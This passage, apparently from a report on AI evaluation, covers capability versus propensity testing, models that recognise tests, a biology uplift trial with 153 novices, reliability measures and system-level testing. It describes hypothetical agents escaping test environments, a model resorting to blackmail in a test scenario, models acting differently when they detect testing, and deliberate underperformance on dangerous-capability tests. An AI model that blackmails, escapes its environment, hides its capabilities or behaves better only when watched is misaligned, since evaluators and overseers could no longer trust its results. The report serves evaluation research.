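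A developer might defend a release by claiming that the model can't help with a chemical attack, or that it won't. A high score on a good test of dangerous chemistry undermines the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Two models that both score 93% on GPQA Diamond could respond differently to the same dangerous request, with one refusing and the other helping. To support the second claim, the developer needs tests of the model's behaviour and its safeguards.

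Capability predicted sycophancy fairly well across 26 models trained in similar ways, so it may carry some information about propensity. But a developer could train the sycophancy out of one of these models without changing its GPQA score. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that a test measures propensity just because its designers meant it to, and recommend checking its correlation with capability each time.

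Capability also determines how much a bad propensity matters. Suppose an agent tries to break out of its test environment on 2% of tasks and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so that it gets out on 0.6% of tasks. If a stronger version succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the rate triples to 1.8%, although the agent is no more inclined to try. Rising reasoning scores are therefore a good reason to test behaviour more carefully, though they can't replace behavioural tests.

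### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour have their own weakness, because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a threat to external validity, since real users' requests rarely contain the cues that reveal a test. Researchers study the effect partly by altering existing tests, which Arcadia Impact lists among the uses of Inspect Evals. If a model behaves worse after they remove these cues, the original result was too favourable.

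Testers can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and the Network asks them to report this count alongside the results. The count is only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring this unmentioned recognition is still an open research problem.

Suppose the institute runs the blackmail test 1,000 times. In 300 runs the model writes that the situation looks like a test, and it uses blackmail in 1% of those. In the other 700 it uses blackmail in 10%. The overall rate is 7.3%, but the 10% is probably a better guide to what would happen in a real company. Suppose also that the model silently recognised the test in half of the 700 runs, and used blackmail in only 1% of those too. The rate in the remaining 350 runs must be 19%. The institute can't tell from its logs whether the right figure is 10% or 19%. The measured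 rate could also be too high, because a model that takes the scenario for a game might behave worse in it than in real life.

Mathematics scores are much less exposed to this problem. A model that recognises an AIME problem as a test question still has to solve it, unless it remembers the answer, which is ordinary contamination. A model could also fail on purpose, and *Early lessons* mentions the concern that somebody might manipulate a system to fail particular tests. Nobody has much reason to hide skill at school mathematics, but a developer that wanted a quick release would benefit from a low score on dangerous chemistry.

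Reasoning benchmarks can serve as a cross-check on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model does very well on the chemistry questions in GPQA but surprisingly badly on a test of dangerous chemistry, the institute should read the transcripts before it accepts the low score. The model may have refused to answer, lacked specialist knowledge or deliberately underperformed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

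The last inference, from what a model can do to what people can do with it, needs a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

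The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Together, these represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. In the trial, four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The difference wasn't significant.

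The other results slightly favour the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%, though this was one of several comparisons. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

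So few people succeeded in the trial that its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

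The trial also suggests why strong test scores might not lead to successful experiments. Benchmarks test models on questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas the trial tested models together with novices, who may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

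This result shouldn't be used as reassurance about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The trial included no models released since. Hong and colleagues say that the trial shouldn't serve as an estimate of the worst case, or of what models could do with extra tools such as automated laboratory equipment. They point to newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that held participants back. People are also getting more used to working with AI.

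The higher benchmark scores since 2025 don't show that the help has grown, either. The trial pooled several models, so it provides a single data point and can't show a trend. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer. It also doesn't cover a complete project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. Participants attended 37 sessions of four hours on average, or about 22,600 hours between them, and the results appeared six months after the last session. *Early lessons* suggests a compromise in which occasional trials establish what level of ability is worrying and cheaper automated tests then track it. For biology, researchers would need trials of several models of different strength to see which automated test best predicts how much people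 improve. A single trial can't establish how well GPQA Diamond predicts that improvement.

Methods for these trials are still being developed. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the methodological problems of uplift studies. Its co-authors include Shen Zhou Hong, first author of the biology trial. NIST's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft.

### What an average leaves out

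Hong and colleagues asked whether a model helps people do harm on purpose. A model can also cause harm by accident, when it fails at a hospital or bank that relies on it. Princeton researchers argue that average accuracy leaves out most of what matters for that risk. They tested their agents in more than 500 benchmark runs, normally five per task, and scored them on 12 measures of reliability.

The average score doesn't show how serious the failures are. Two agents that each complete 950 of 1,000 requests correctly both score 95%, even if one agent's 50 failures are all results in the wrong format and the other's include a deleted customer database. The researchers also found that agents often coped well with server failures but could fail when a request was worded slightly differently, and that most couldn't tell which tasks they were likely to get wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the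 time may be fine as an assistant to somebody who checks its work but unfit to work alone.

Unreliability affects deliberate misuse differently. In the biology trial, the models' mistakes may have protected the public because beginners couldn't spot them, but unreliability hardly hinders a hacker, who can keep trying until an attempt works.

Testers could carry out most of the remedies Princeton proposes in an ordinary harness. They would repeat each task, reword the prompts, simulate faults, ask the model how confident it is and search the transcripts for broken rules. The objection is therefore to reporting a single average, and harnesses already store much of what a fuller report would need. Princeton calls its findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks. Wrong answer keys also distort some of these measures more than they distort accuracy, for example by making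 an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

The Network describes pressure to test whatever a machine can easily mark, which raises a harder objection about what automated tests cover. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft of NIST AI 800-2 says that automated benchmarks work best on structured, checkable tasks that stay the same over time, and less well on tasks that are subjective, changeable or involve people. GPQA Diamond is close to ideal by that description, whereas the biology trial, which came much closer to the harm in question, depended on people throughout.

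Judge models let machines mark a wider range of work, but better scoring will help only partly. In the biology trial, the expensive part was watching what 153 people did over eight weeks. Scoring wasn't the main difficulty, because instruments counted the living cells and measured the DNA. The Network advises treating the choice to automate as a design decision in its own right, and using automated tests for screening alongside regular human review.

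Governments are also starting to test whole systems, meaning a model together with the data, tools and filters around it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says that a strong result on standard benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond doesn't guarantee that a model is fit for use. A system that drafts medical notes should be tested on real consultation summaries instead of multiple-choice questions. Singapore AISI also recommends listing unacceptable failures, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop, whatever its overall score. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of a system's real-world effects.

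Tests tailored in this way are more informative about one hospital's system, but their results are harder to compare with those from other systems. Singapore AISI lists comparability among the unsolved problems, and it is the main strength of running GPQA Diamond in a shared harness. An institute that has to watch dozens of new models a year will probably keep using the common test to choose which models to examine and tailored tests to judge particular uses.
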